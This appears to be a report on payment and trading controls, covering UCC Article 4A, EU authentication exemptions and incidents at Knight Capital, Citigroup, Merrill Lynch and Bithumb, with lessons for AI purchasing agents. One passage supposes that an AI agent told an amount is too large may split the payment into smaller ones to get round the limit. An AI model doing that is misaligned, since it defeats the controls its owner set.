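The case depended on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on wire transfers between businesses and banks. Mississippi had adopted the whole article, and the parties agreed that its version applied. A separate federal law covers consumers' transfers.

Under Article 4A, the bank normally bears the loss when a thief sends a payment in a customer's name. It can shift the loss by proving that the customer authorised the payment or is bound by it under the law of agency. More often, it relies on a security procedure that it agreed with the customer. In that case, it has to meet these conditions:

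- The procedure was a commercially reasonable way to guard against unauthorised payments.
- The bank accepted the payment in good faith.
- The bank followed the procedure and any written instructions from the customer that restricted payments.

If a customer turns down a commercially reasonable procedure that the bank offered, and agrees in writing to be bound by payments made under another one, the customer bears the loss. This is why BancorpSouth's offer of dual control counted in its favour even though Choice never used it, and why the signed waiver mattered.

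To decide whether a procedure is commercially reasonable, a court considers the customer's wishes and circumstances, including the size, type and frequency of its usual payments. It also considers the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers generally use. A procedure doesn't have to be the best available. According to the official commentary, the law should encourage banks to take reasonable precautions without making them "insurers against fraud".

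The court rejected Choice's argument that a reasonable procedure must include a person who looks at each payment for anything unusual. Under the statute, judges must consider a customer's usual payments when they assess the procedure, but banks don't have to check every payment against them. A BancorpSouth executive testified that it wasn't practical for the bank to review tens of thousands of transfers by hand, and Choice offered no contrary evidence.

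The court used the FFIEC's 2005 guidance as the general standard, which both sides accepted. The guidance called for at least two kinds of proof of identity, such as a password and a recognised computer. BancorpSouth's basic checks met that standard, but its own expert acknowledged that by 2009 thieves could imitate a customer's computer. The court noted that the two checks alone may therefore have been inadequate by 2010, but the bank's offer of dual control made up for any shortfall.

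Nonbinding guidance can thus determine the outcome of a lawsuit. The 2021 guidance is expressly not intended to set a compliance standard under other laws, but the title of a law-firm note, NextGen Financial Services Report's *An Enhanced Standard of Commercial Reasonableness for Security Procedures* (2021), presents it as a higher standard for commercial reasonableness. A bank that offered less than the guidance describes would find it harder to defend itself.

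Choice also argued that the bank should have noticed the payment's memo line, "invoice:equipment", since an escrow company has little use for equipment. The court held that good faith didn't require staff to remember what business each of the bank's 400,000 customers was in. It contrasted the case with one in which a bank had allowed $5 million of overdrafts on an account that usually held nothing.

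The ruling seems harsh on a small company that had asked for help four months before the theft. But BancorpSouth had explained the risk and twice offered a suitable remedy, and only Choice could decide how its own staff worked. A business that lets an AI agent send payments with its real credentials would probably be in a weaker position than Choice, because its bank could argue that the business had authorised the agent's payments, including the mistaken ones.

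### European exemptions: small totals and low fraud

EU law itself sets amounts, but for proof of identity rather than for a second approver. Customers must generally confirm an electronic payment with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are. One person can supply both, for example with a phone and a fingerprint, so this isn't dual authorization. For remote payments, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 also ties the confirmation to a specific amount and payee, so a customer who confirms an €80 purchase from one shop hasn't approved an €800 payment or a payment to another shop.

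The regulation exempts small payments, but only until they add up:

| Payment | Limit per payment | Limit since the last identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |
| Remote, such as online | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |

A provider may limit either the total value or the number of contactless payments. If it limits only the number, a thief can take €250 instead of €150.

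A separate exemption allows larger remote payments if the provider has little fraud. The provider has to analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as unusual spending or malware. It must also keep its fraud rate at or below a reference rate, which falls as the ceiling rises:

| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
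| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type. It includes fraud that the provider later recovers and payments for which the customer proved their identity. If the rate stays above the reference rate for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption at that ceiling. This rule doesn't exempt payments above €500, however low the fraud rate.

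Britain inherited these rules, and the FCA loosened the contactless part in March 2026. In the EU, Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation, which would replace much of the directive behind the rules.

Tying the ceiling to a measured record is attractive for AI agents, which could earn higher limits by making few mistakes. This works for a payment company because it handles so many payments that one fraud barely changes its rate, but one mistake can change a single agent's rate much more. If an agent spends €100,000 in a quarter and makes one bad purchase of €50, its error rate is 0.05 per cent, already too high for the €500 ceiling on card payments. A bad purchase of €200 would put it above all three reference rates. A supplier running thousands of similar agents could measure their errors together, but the average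 would be less informative for an owner whose agent does unusual work.

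## Trading incident reports: Knight Capital, Citigroup and limits set too high

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The Market Access Rule was already fully in force. Knight had set limits on its positions, but none could stop its computers from sending orders. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch did have limits that blocked orders, but many were set far too high to catch the mistakes they were meant for.

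### Knight Capital: a router that lost count

According to the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the fault was in code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight's order router split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete.

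Knight left Power Peg on its servers after 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when to stop, but this did no harm while it stayed switched off.

In July 2012 Knight prepared its router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, where the flag still started Power Peg.

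When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth received orders with the flag and began sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recognised that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. (When the SEC (2013) announced the case, it spoke of more than 4 million orders, but its formal order makes clear that this is the number of completed trades.)

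Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, though the figure often quoted is $440 million. Its trading also moved prices for other traders. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

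Staff had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them before the open.

Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so customer orders reaching them set off the same fault. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Trying to repair a fault before understanding it may well make it worse, whereas disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause.

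### Knight's $2 million limit

The unwanted shares collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million gross position limit on this account but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

The SEC's figures for purchases and short sales add up to a gross position of $6.65 billion, which Knight built up in 45 minutes, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the whole position went through the 33 Account, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in roughly 0.8 seconds at that pace, and it ended at more than 3,300 times the limit. The pace at the open was probably slower, since only one server was faulty at first, but even at an eighth of the average pace, the account would have reached its limit in under seven seconds.

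The loss was about 7 per cent of the gross position, roughly twice the percentage that Citigroup lost on its mistaken sales in 2022. At that rate, a hard block at $2 million would have kept the loss to about $140,000. That limit might have been impractical, because the account also held positions from other sources and could have reached it on an ordinary busy day. A block at $100 million would still have prevented nearly all of the loss. It would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million, and probably less because smaller trades move prices less.

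Knight's other controls had different gaps:

- Some trading groups had position limits, but these left out orders that Knight had sent and not yet completed.
- Knight had no capital threshold for the whole firm that could automatically block orders.
- A price cap stopped the router from bidding more than 9.5 per cent above the best offer in the market, or selling at more than 9.5 per cent below the best bid. It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, and all 212 customer orders were of that kind.
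- Several systems checked orders for errors before they reached the router, but the customers' orders were correct at that point.

Even if the price cap had applied, it would have been a weak defence, because it used the market price when the customer's order arrived. It would have had no effect in stocks whose prices moved by less than 9.5 per cent. A cap on the size of each order would have been even less effective, since the average trade was for about 100 shares. The SEC instead mentions a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If a customer has ordered 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, any further purchase for that order is an error, regardless of its size or price.

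An AI agent can fail in the same way when its owner approves a task but nothing checks the payments that follow. Suppose the owner approves the purchase of one laptop, and the agent tries again each time a shop's website is slow to confirm the order. The agent might pay for five laptops, with each payment within the transaction limit. The check has to compare the payments with the approved task and come after the last software that can create or repeat a payment.

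Knight relied on people to notice when a limit had been passed. Its main monitoring screen, PMON, showed positions only after the trades, and senior staff saw a large volume building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. But the screen didn't show the account's limit, so viewers had to know already that it was $2 million. It produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and its figures became late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly work out where the shares were coming from.

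### The second technician

Nobody checked the technician's work on the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure for installing code on the router, although other groups in the firm had them for their work, and it didn't require a second technician to review the installation. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident.

That check would have been a form of dual authorization, applied to a software change instead of a payment. It would have taken little time, because Knight changed the router's code far less often than it sent orders, and checking eight servers takes minutes. No second person could have reviewed 4 million trades. The result of the check would also have been easy to judge, since every server should have contained the same code. An owner of AI agents might similarly get more from having a second person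 review changes to an agent's instructions, software and limits than from having one approve each purchase.

The SEC says only that a double-check "could" have prevented the loss. A second technician might have checked only the same seven servers, or signed off without checking any. A program that compared the code on all eight servers would have been more reliable, and a hard block on the firm's total position would have limited the loss even if both checks had failed.

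Knight had already had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from its weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, partly by making it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight's compliance reviews had a similar weakness. Before the Market Access Rule took effect, staff listed Knight's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or the fact that the monitoring screen couldn't block an order. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule.

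Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what the fault had cost the firm.

### Citigroup: $58 million in the wrong field

Citigroup's London trading firm did connect its limits to its order system, and in May 2022 those limits stopped most of a mistaken order. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, each published a notice on the case on 17 May 2024.

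The error happened on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A client wanted to sell futures on a global share index, and a trader meant to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The spreadsheet tool that traders could use to work out such a basket (a group of shares traded together) was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly in the order system.

The system accepted either an amount of money or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the entry created a basket of 349 orders with a notional value of $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

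A missing price then hid the mistake. The trader checked the order in a field that normally showed its total value, but the data feed behind that field was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number and continued. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them. If the system had shown an error or refused the order when it had no price, the trader would have had a reason to look again.

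At 8:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down.

The most useful soft warning should have been the one for any basket worth more than $100 million. It did appear, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system couldn't find the basket's value, and the PRA notes that it was at the bottom of the list. The trader overrode the soft warnings. A final confirmation box then showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

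An AI agent would read all 711 lines, but it could still conclude that the warnings were false alarms if it had made the same mistake and checked its work in the same faulty field. It could also click "Override" much faster than a person can.

### What stopped most of the basket

The FCA's table follows the orders through Citigroup's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Notional value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
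| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Stopped there on entry | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

These figures explain why accounts of the case give different amounts for the error. The $196 billion in both regulators' notices is the amount that left the order system, and the $189 billion is the amount that reached the algorithm. The $255 billion that the FCA's press release describes as blocked by controls is the sum of $248 billion and $7 billion. The seven orders in the second group failed because of missing data and closed markets, not because of a limit on size.

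The last three lines don't quite add up, since $189 billion minus $163 billion is $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. The $1.4 billion difference equals the value of the shares Citigroup sold, which may explain it, but rounding in the larger figures could also produce a gap of that size. By the end, 283 of the 284 orders had been partly carried out, not just the 42 that remained free to trade, so the algorithm had sold some shares under most of the suspended orders before the controls stopped them.

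The algorithm the trader had chosen also happened to limit the damage, because it spread sales over the day in line with normal trading volume instead of offering $189 billion of shares at once. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes.

The trader found the error at 9:07 while looking at a separate risk system for another reason. The system showed a position of $800 million and rising on one side of the market, when it should have shown about $1.1 billion on the other side. After several attempts, the trader cancelled everything at 9:10:30, just under 14 minutes after the sales began.

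Hard blocks and suspensions had stopped most of the basket, but Citigroup depended on someone noticing to stop the rest. If nobody had, the algorithm could have gone on selling the $24.6 billion still free to trade. At the 3.4 per cent that the bank lost on the first $1.4 billion, selling all of it would have cost more than $800 million instead of $48 million.

The teams responsible for noticing the problem missed it. The desk that normally watched such orders had handed over to another desk at 8:48 because of planned leave. Eight minutes later the system sent 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million, and the covering desk didn't pass them on. As the market fell, the covering desk's staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. A third team, whose job was to watch for disorderly markets, sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader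 had cancelled the orders.

That third team's system filtered out most of the alerts. The FCA reports that it removed all but eight of the information alerts, while the PRA's summary puts the number removed at 226 of 234 suspension alerts, which also leaves eight. On either count, the team did not see most of the order's value.

### Limits far above ordinary orders

Citigroup's main hard blocks in London rejected any single order in a basket above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trader meant to enter a basket of 349 orders averaging about $166,000 each, so the $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times the intended average order. Even in the mistaken basket, the average order was only about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed.

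Citigroup had no hard block on a basket's total value in London, although its New York desk had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022. Both regulators concluded that such a block would have stopped the mistaken $444 billion basket, which was 111 times New York's limit.

Another control existed in London but didn't cover this order. It blocked orders sent straight to an exchange if they exceeded 95 per cent of the number of shares traded on an average day. Orders sent through the algorithms got only a soft warning, at 30 per cent. According to the FCA, the 95 per cent block would have cancelled every order in the mistaken basket.

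A third control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the permitted move from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. On 2 May 2022 this control stopped eight orders worth $2.4 billion, and it would have stopped more at 5 per cent. A limit raised for an emergency should have an expiry date, so that keeping it high requires a new decision.

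Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup introduced the $4 billion block on baskets in London, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, extended the 95 per cent block to the algorithms and returned the price control to 5 per cent.

The $4 billion block is still high, at 69 times the basket the trader meant to enter and 40 times the level at which the system warned about a large basket. It would let through a basket 50 times too large, worth $2.9 billion. It would also have let through the $1.4 billion of shares that Citigroup sold by mistake, had the trader entered exactly that amount. The new limit on single orders isn't enough by itself either, because 349 orders of $250 million come to $87 billion. The block based on daily volume may therefore stop more mid-sized errors than either dollar limit, especially in shares that trade little.

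### Citigroup's earlier incidents

The PRA's notice covers four years, and its account of smaller incidents shows how Citigroup's controls had weakened before 2022.

In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the €20 million limit for one order. Citigroup's execution desk split the purchase into two smaller orders and sent the first, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. The desk didn't know about the matching sale, which the exchange had also rejected. The large purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

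When the exchange's limit stopped the order, staff treated the limit as an obstacle to get around, and nobody asked what the order was for. After the incident, Citigroup decided that a senior desk head had to approve in advance any order without a price limit. An AI agent that receives the message "amount too large" may also split a payment into smaller ones, unless a cumulative limit covers the pieces or the agent has to stop and ask.

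In November 2020 a trader closed a pop-up about price limits that signalled a real software fault. The loss was minor. The trader explained that market data problems often triggered these pop-ups, so traders had learned that they usually didn't matter. Internal reviews that year had found that managers of a neighbouring business didn't monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks. A count of overrides would have shown which warnings traders no longer took seriously.

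Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders also made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients, without the required approval from a risk committee. They didn't know they needed approval, and only 31 of the changes raised the limit, which suggests ignorance more than an attempt to avoid control. But the system shouldn't have let them make the changes.

The May 2021 incident resembles Knight's. Citigroup had asked its technology team to switch off some order-router checks that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's checks for duplicate orders, volume and price. Four months later, one client's order set off a stream of about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed the stream at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup's staff stopped it at 2:45, after the router had generated 1,066,493 orders.

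Sending that number of orders at 600 a second takes about half an hour, so the router had probably been repeating the order for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's own monitoring showed nothing because it relied on the checks to raise an alarm, which they can't do when switched off. To find such a failure, someone has to send a test order that the check should reject and see whether it does.

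The PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls before 2022. It also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them, which would have been the obvious way to find a block that applied on one route but not another.

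### Merrill Lynch: hard blocks at 25 million shares

In September 2016 the SEC penalised Merrill Lynch for controls that failed to stop mistaken orders, mainly because many of its hard blocks were too high (settled order, Release 34-78929, in NYU Law's database of enforcement cases). Merrill had set its controls at levels "so high that it rendered them ineffective", according to the order as quoted by Lofchie (2016) in *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations*. Merrill also lacked some required controls, including those for fixed-income securities (Lofchie, 2016).

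SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* reports that in July 2011 most orders from the Merrill Lynch unit that traded shares for institutions faced hard blocks at $250 million and at between 5 million and 25 million shares. Other units had similar limits. Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of these limits.

According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal 63 days of normal trading. After the investigation began, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which suggests that the old limits were far higher than its traders needed.

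The SEC found that Merrill had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Three of its mistaken orders show how far below the limits a harmful order could be:

| Stock | Shares ordered | What went wrong | Price effect |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Tyco, September 2012 | 200,000 | The trader sent the order for immediate execution instead of spreading it over the day | Up 4% in under 2 seconds |
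| Qualys, April 2013 | 381,020 | The firm used the wrong algorithm | Down more than 99% in under 2 seconds |
| Anadarko, May 2013 | 400,000, then 150,000 | The trader used an aggressive strategy just before the close | From $90.24 to $0.01 |

A limit of 5 million shares was 25 times the Tyco order and 13 times the Qualys order. The first Anadarko order, worth about $36 million at the starting price, was also far below $250 million.

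Lower limits alone might not have solved the problem, because at least two of the three orders were dangerous more for their speed than their size. Merrill's client wanted to trade 200,000 Tyco shares, but over a whole day. According to Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), the first Anadarko order came to about 12 per cent of the stock's average daily volume, so Citigroup's 30 per cent warning wouldn't have caught it. A limit of 50,000 shares could have prevented such a sale if Merrill had applied it to each piece it sent to the market, but the algorithm could still have sent many pieces in quick succession. A price check would have been more direct, because an order to sell a $90 share for a cent is clearly a mistake.

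The exchanges found the size limits too high to prevent mistakes "without additional erroneous order controls", and some of Merrill's desks had missed the July 2011 deadline for introducing a price check. A high size limit can be reasonable if another control catches the errors below it.

A single limit for every stock will also be wrong for many of them. Five million shares may be a sensible maximum for a company whose shares trade in the hundreds of millions each day, but it is far too high for one that trades 79,000. Citigroup's blocks based on average daily volume adjust to each stock automatically. An AI purchasing agent would have the same problem if its only limit were $5,000, set to allow for occasional laptops. That limit would let through an order for printer paper a hundred times too large, so separate limits for each type of purchase would work better.

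Merrill did review its controls, but like Knight, it confirmed that they worked as expected without checking whether the thresholds could stop a mistake. Between July 2011 and October 2014, it filed more than 200 requests with the exchanges to cancel clearly mistaken trades. Running those orders through the existing limits would have shown how many passed.

The SEC fined Merrill $12.5 million, its highest penalty until then for a breach of the Market Access Rule, and the six exchanges fined it another $3 million. Merrill neither admitted nor denied the findings. The exchanges gave some relief to investors who had traded with Merrill by cancelling every Anadarko trade at or below $87.56.

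### How often do limits work?

Incident reports are good evidence of how a limit failed. The investigators had access to internal records, and their accounts of Knight and Citigroup identify individual servers and give times to the second. The settlements leave some room for doubt, because no court tested the findings and the firms had reasons to accept them quickly. But the main facts, such as a $2 million limit that blocked nothing, are simple and would have been easy to dispute if false.

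The reports are a poor guide to how often limits fail. Suppose two firms each enter 1,000 mistaken orders over several years, and one firm's limits stop 990 of them while the other's stop only 500. At either firm, one of the orders that gets through could move the market, and the two incident reports might look alike. To compare the firms' limits, a reader would need to know how many mistaken orders each firm blocked.

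Merrill's 200 requests to cancel trades cover only mistakes that had already reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on baskets for nine years before the London error, but neither British notice records whether it ever stopped an order. Ten stopped orders would be strong evidence for such a block, but zero would be harder to interpret, because New York might simply have had no error that large.

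Citigroup's internal audits come closer to a general measure. In June 2018 auditors rated the controls of its Delta One trading business, where the 2022 error happened, 79 per cent effective. In November 2020 they judged only 61 per cent of 31 controls effective. Three of the 31 were automated, and eight were designed to prevent errors rather than detect them later. These figures did point to a weak business before the 2022 error. But the percentage of controls that are effective doesn't measure the percentage of errors stopped, because one good hard block can stop more errors than 20 weak checks.

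In the Citigroup case, the limits mostly worked. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket and later controls suspended orders worth $163 billion, together about 93 per cent of the total. The public learned of this only because the remaining orders caused a loss. If London had had New York's block, the basket would have been rejected with an error message at 8:56, and there would probably have been no public notice.

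Investigators also look for a missing control that would have stopped the error, and with hindsight they can nearly always find one. They seldom count the legitimate orders it would have blocked. The reports don't show how often New York's $4 billion limit delayed a genuine trade, or what, if anything, Merrill's clients lost when the firm cut its limits to 50,000 shares.

Firms could supply both numbers from their own logs if they recorded every rejected order and later marked it as a mistake or a genuine trade. The owner of an AI agent can keep the same records from the first day. A limit that blocks 40 purchases in a month is worth keeping if 38 of them were mistakes. If 38 were genuine, the owner should probably raise or redesign the limit before someone gets used to overriding it.

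## Payment incident reports: when two approvals did not stop a transfer

On 11 August 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main banking subsidiary, mistakenly sent about $894 million of its own money to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It had meant to send them $7.8 million in interest. Three people had approved the transaction, including everyone whose job was to catch the mistake. Citigroup's 2022 trading error, by contrast, began with one trader who clicked through the warnings.

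### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

In 2016 Revlon took out a $1.8 billion loan, due in 2023. Citibank collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020 some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and for convenience Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest owed so far.

The Second Circuit's 2022 appeal decision, *Citibank v. Brigade*, explains why this small payment involved such a large sum. The easiest and perhaps the only way to make it in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders. The principal, the amount still owed on the loan itself, would go to a "wash account" inside the bank, and staff would then set up the loan again for the remaining lenders. Even the correct transaction therefore contained an entry of $894 million, so the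 amount alone was no reason to object.

Citibank applied what it called a "six-eye" procedure, which is dual authorization with a third person added:

1. The maker, who worked for the outsourcing company Wipro, entered the payment in Flexcube.
2. The checker, a Wipro team manager, reviewed the entry.
3. The approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, made the final check.

Judge Jesse Furman, who decided the case in 2021, traced the error to three fields on one screen. Most Flexcube payments went to outsiders, so the software sent money out of the bank unless the user redirected it. To redirect the principal, the user had to enter the wash account in the fields "Principal", "Front" and "Fund". The maker entered it only in "Principal". Citibank's manual listed all three fields, but the maker, the checker and the approver all believed that one was enough. The appeal court largely adopted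 Furman's account of the facts.

Anyone reviewing the entry with that belief would see the wash account next to the word "Principal" and conclude that the principal was staying in the bank. The checker told the approver by email that the principal was going to the wash account, and the approver replied that it looked good. Flexcube then warned the checker that money would leave the bank, but didn't show how much. The checker expected the interest to leave, so the warning seemed to fit the plan. A warning that gave the total, about $902 million, would have contradicted what all three believed.

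The transfers went out at about 6 p.m., little more than an hour after the team received its instruction to proceed.

A fixed transaction limit would probably not have helped, because a team that services loans of this size must sometimes send repayments this large. A better check would have been a hard block on paying lenders more than the borrower had paid in. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so the block would have stopped the principal from going out, whichever fields the maker had filled in. After Knight Capital's loss, the SEC suggested a similar check that would compare the orders leaving Knight's router with those entering it.

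### Who kept the money

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Many lenders returned a total of about $385 million, according to Courthouse News, but the others kept about $500 million.

These lenders had a strong reason to refuse to return the money. Traders considered Revlon deeply insolvent, and its loan was selling for 20 to 30 per cent of its face value. At that price, the lenders' $500 million claim was worth $100 million to $150 million, so keeping the payment left them at least $350 million better off. All but one of the fund managers in the case had also just authorised a lawsuit against Revlon and Citibank over the loan's collateral, which they filed about 20 hours after the mistaken transfers.

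In February 2021 Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. New York law normally requires people to return mistaken payments, but an exception called discharge for value lets some creditors keep money they are owed. In September 2022 the Second Circuit overturned the ruling because the lenders had had notice of the mistake and because Revlon's debt wasn't due for another three years. That December all ten remaining creditors signed an agreement to return the money, BNN Bloomberg reported.

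Citibank's loss soon fell from $894 million to about $500 million, but it took more than two years to fall to little more than the bank's legal costs. The appeal court's second reason also suggests a risk for AI agents that pay bills. If an agent pays a supplier's overdue invoice against its owner's instructions, the supplier may have a better claim to keep the money than Revlon's lenders had, because Revlon's loan was not yet due.

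### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times first reported the error ten months later, citing an internal account and people familiar with the event, and Citigroup confirmed the mistake. The report also appeared in The Irish Times as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

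In mid-March, a screen for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments, totaling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Staff soon cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in the system. Citigroup's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

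A second official checked the transaction and also missed the error, and the bank processed the credit at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the cause. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The third employee caught the error by looking at the transaction's effect on the accounts, whereas the maker and the official who checked the entry had looked at the transaction itself. Citigroup's trader in 2022 likewise discovered the mistaken share sales in a separate risk system, after the order screen had shown a reassuring number.

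The backup screen evidently had no limit on the amount, or had one above $81 trillion. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) gives the bank's market value as about $150 billion, so the credit was about 540 times what the bank was worth. A $1 trillion limit would have rejected the credit and would rarely have delayed a genuine payment.

Citigroup told Lake that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. This is the bank's own claim, but it is plausible, because the entry only moved money between two of Citigroup's internal accounts and the bank didn't have $81 trillion to send. It suggests that Citigroup had controls to block outgoing payments but relied on people to catch errors in internal entries.

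That month, an employee in Citigroup's wealth business made a smaller mistake, pasting an account number into the amount field, and the bank nearly moved about $6 billion to a customer's account (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*). The amount was more than a thousand times too large, and staff noticed it on the next business day. This mistake would have been harder to block than the larger one because a $1 trillion ceiling would have let it through. A check against the customer's usual transfers would probably have caught it, as would a rule rejecting any amount identical to an account number on the same form.

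Citigroup has since built a companywide tool to vet large, unusual payments and has fully automated the process behind the $81 trillion error. Automation removes the risk that an employee leaves 15 zeros in a field. But it may also remove the people who might notice an absurd amount, so an automated process needs a maximum payment amount even more than a manual one does.

### Bithumb and Paxos: more than the institution held

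On the evening of 6 February 2026, Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, tried to pay customers a total of 620,000 won (about $425) in a promotion. It used the wrong unit and credited them with 620,000 bitcoin, each worth nearly 100 million won. The Free Press Journal, citing the Yonhap news agency, put the total at more than 60 trillion won ($41 billion), which Bithumb apparently didn't have.

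Bithumb's credits, like Citigroup's, existed only in its own records, but its customers could sell them at once. Some did, and the price of bitcoin on the exchange fell sharply. The South Korean Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026) confirms the error and mentions Bithumb's plan to compensate affected users. Bithumb recovered nearly all the bitcoin, but 125 were still missing four days later, according to The Block's *South Korea launches probe into Bithumb over $43 billion fat-finger incident* (2026). The Block's figures imply that these were worth nearly $9 million, about 20,000 times the amount Bithumb had meant to give away.

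No second person approved Bithumb's mistaken bitcoin payout. Critics quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* blamed the lack of a second approval, and Financial News (2026) traced the error to a basic failure of internal controls during a system upgrade. A second approver might well have noticed that the payout was entered in bitcoin when the promotion called for won.

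The regulator also wanted a check that doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error. Under the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), exchanges were to have systems by May 2026 that compare their records with the coins in their wallets in real time. This would reveal a credit that no coins support, but to prevent one, the exchange has to run the comparison before it posts the credit and reject the credit if the coins aren't there.

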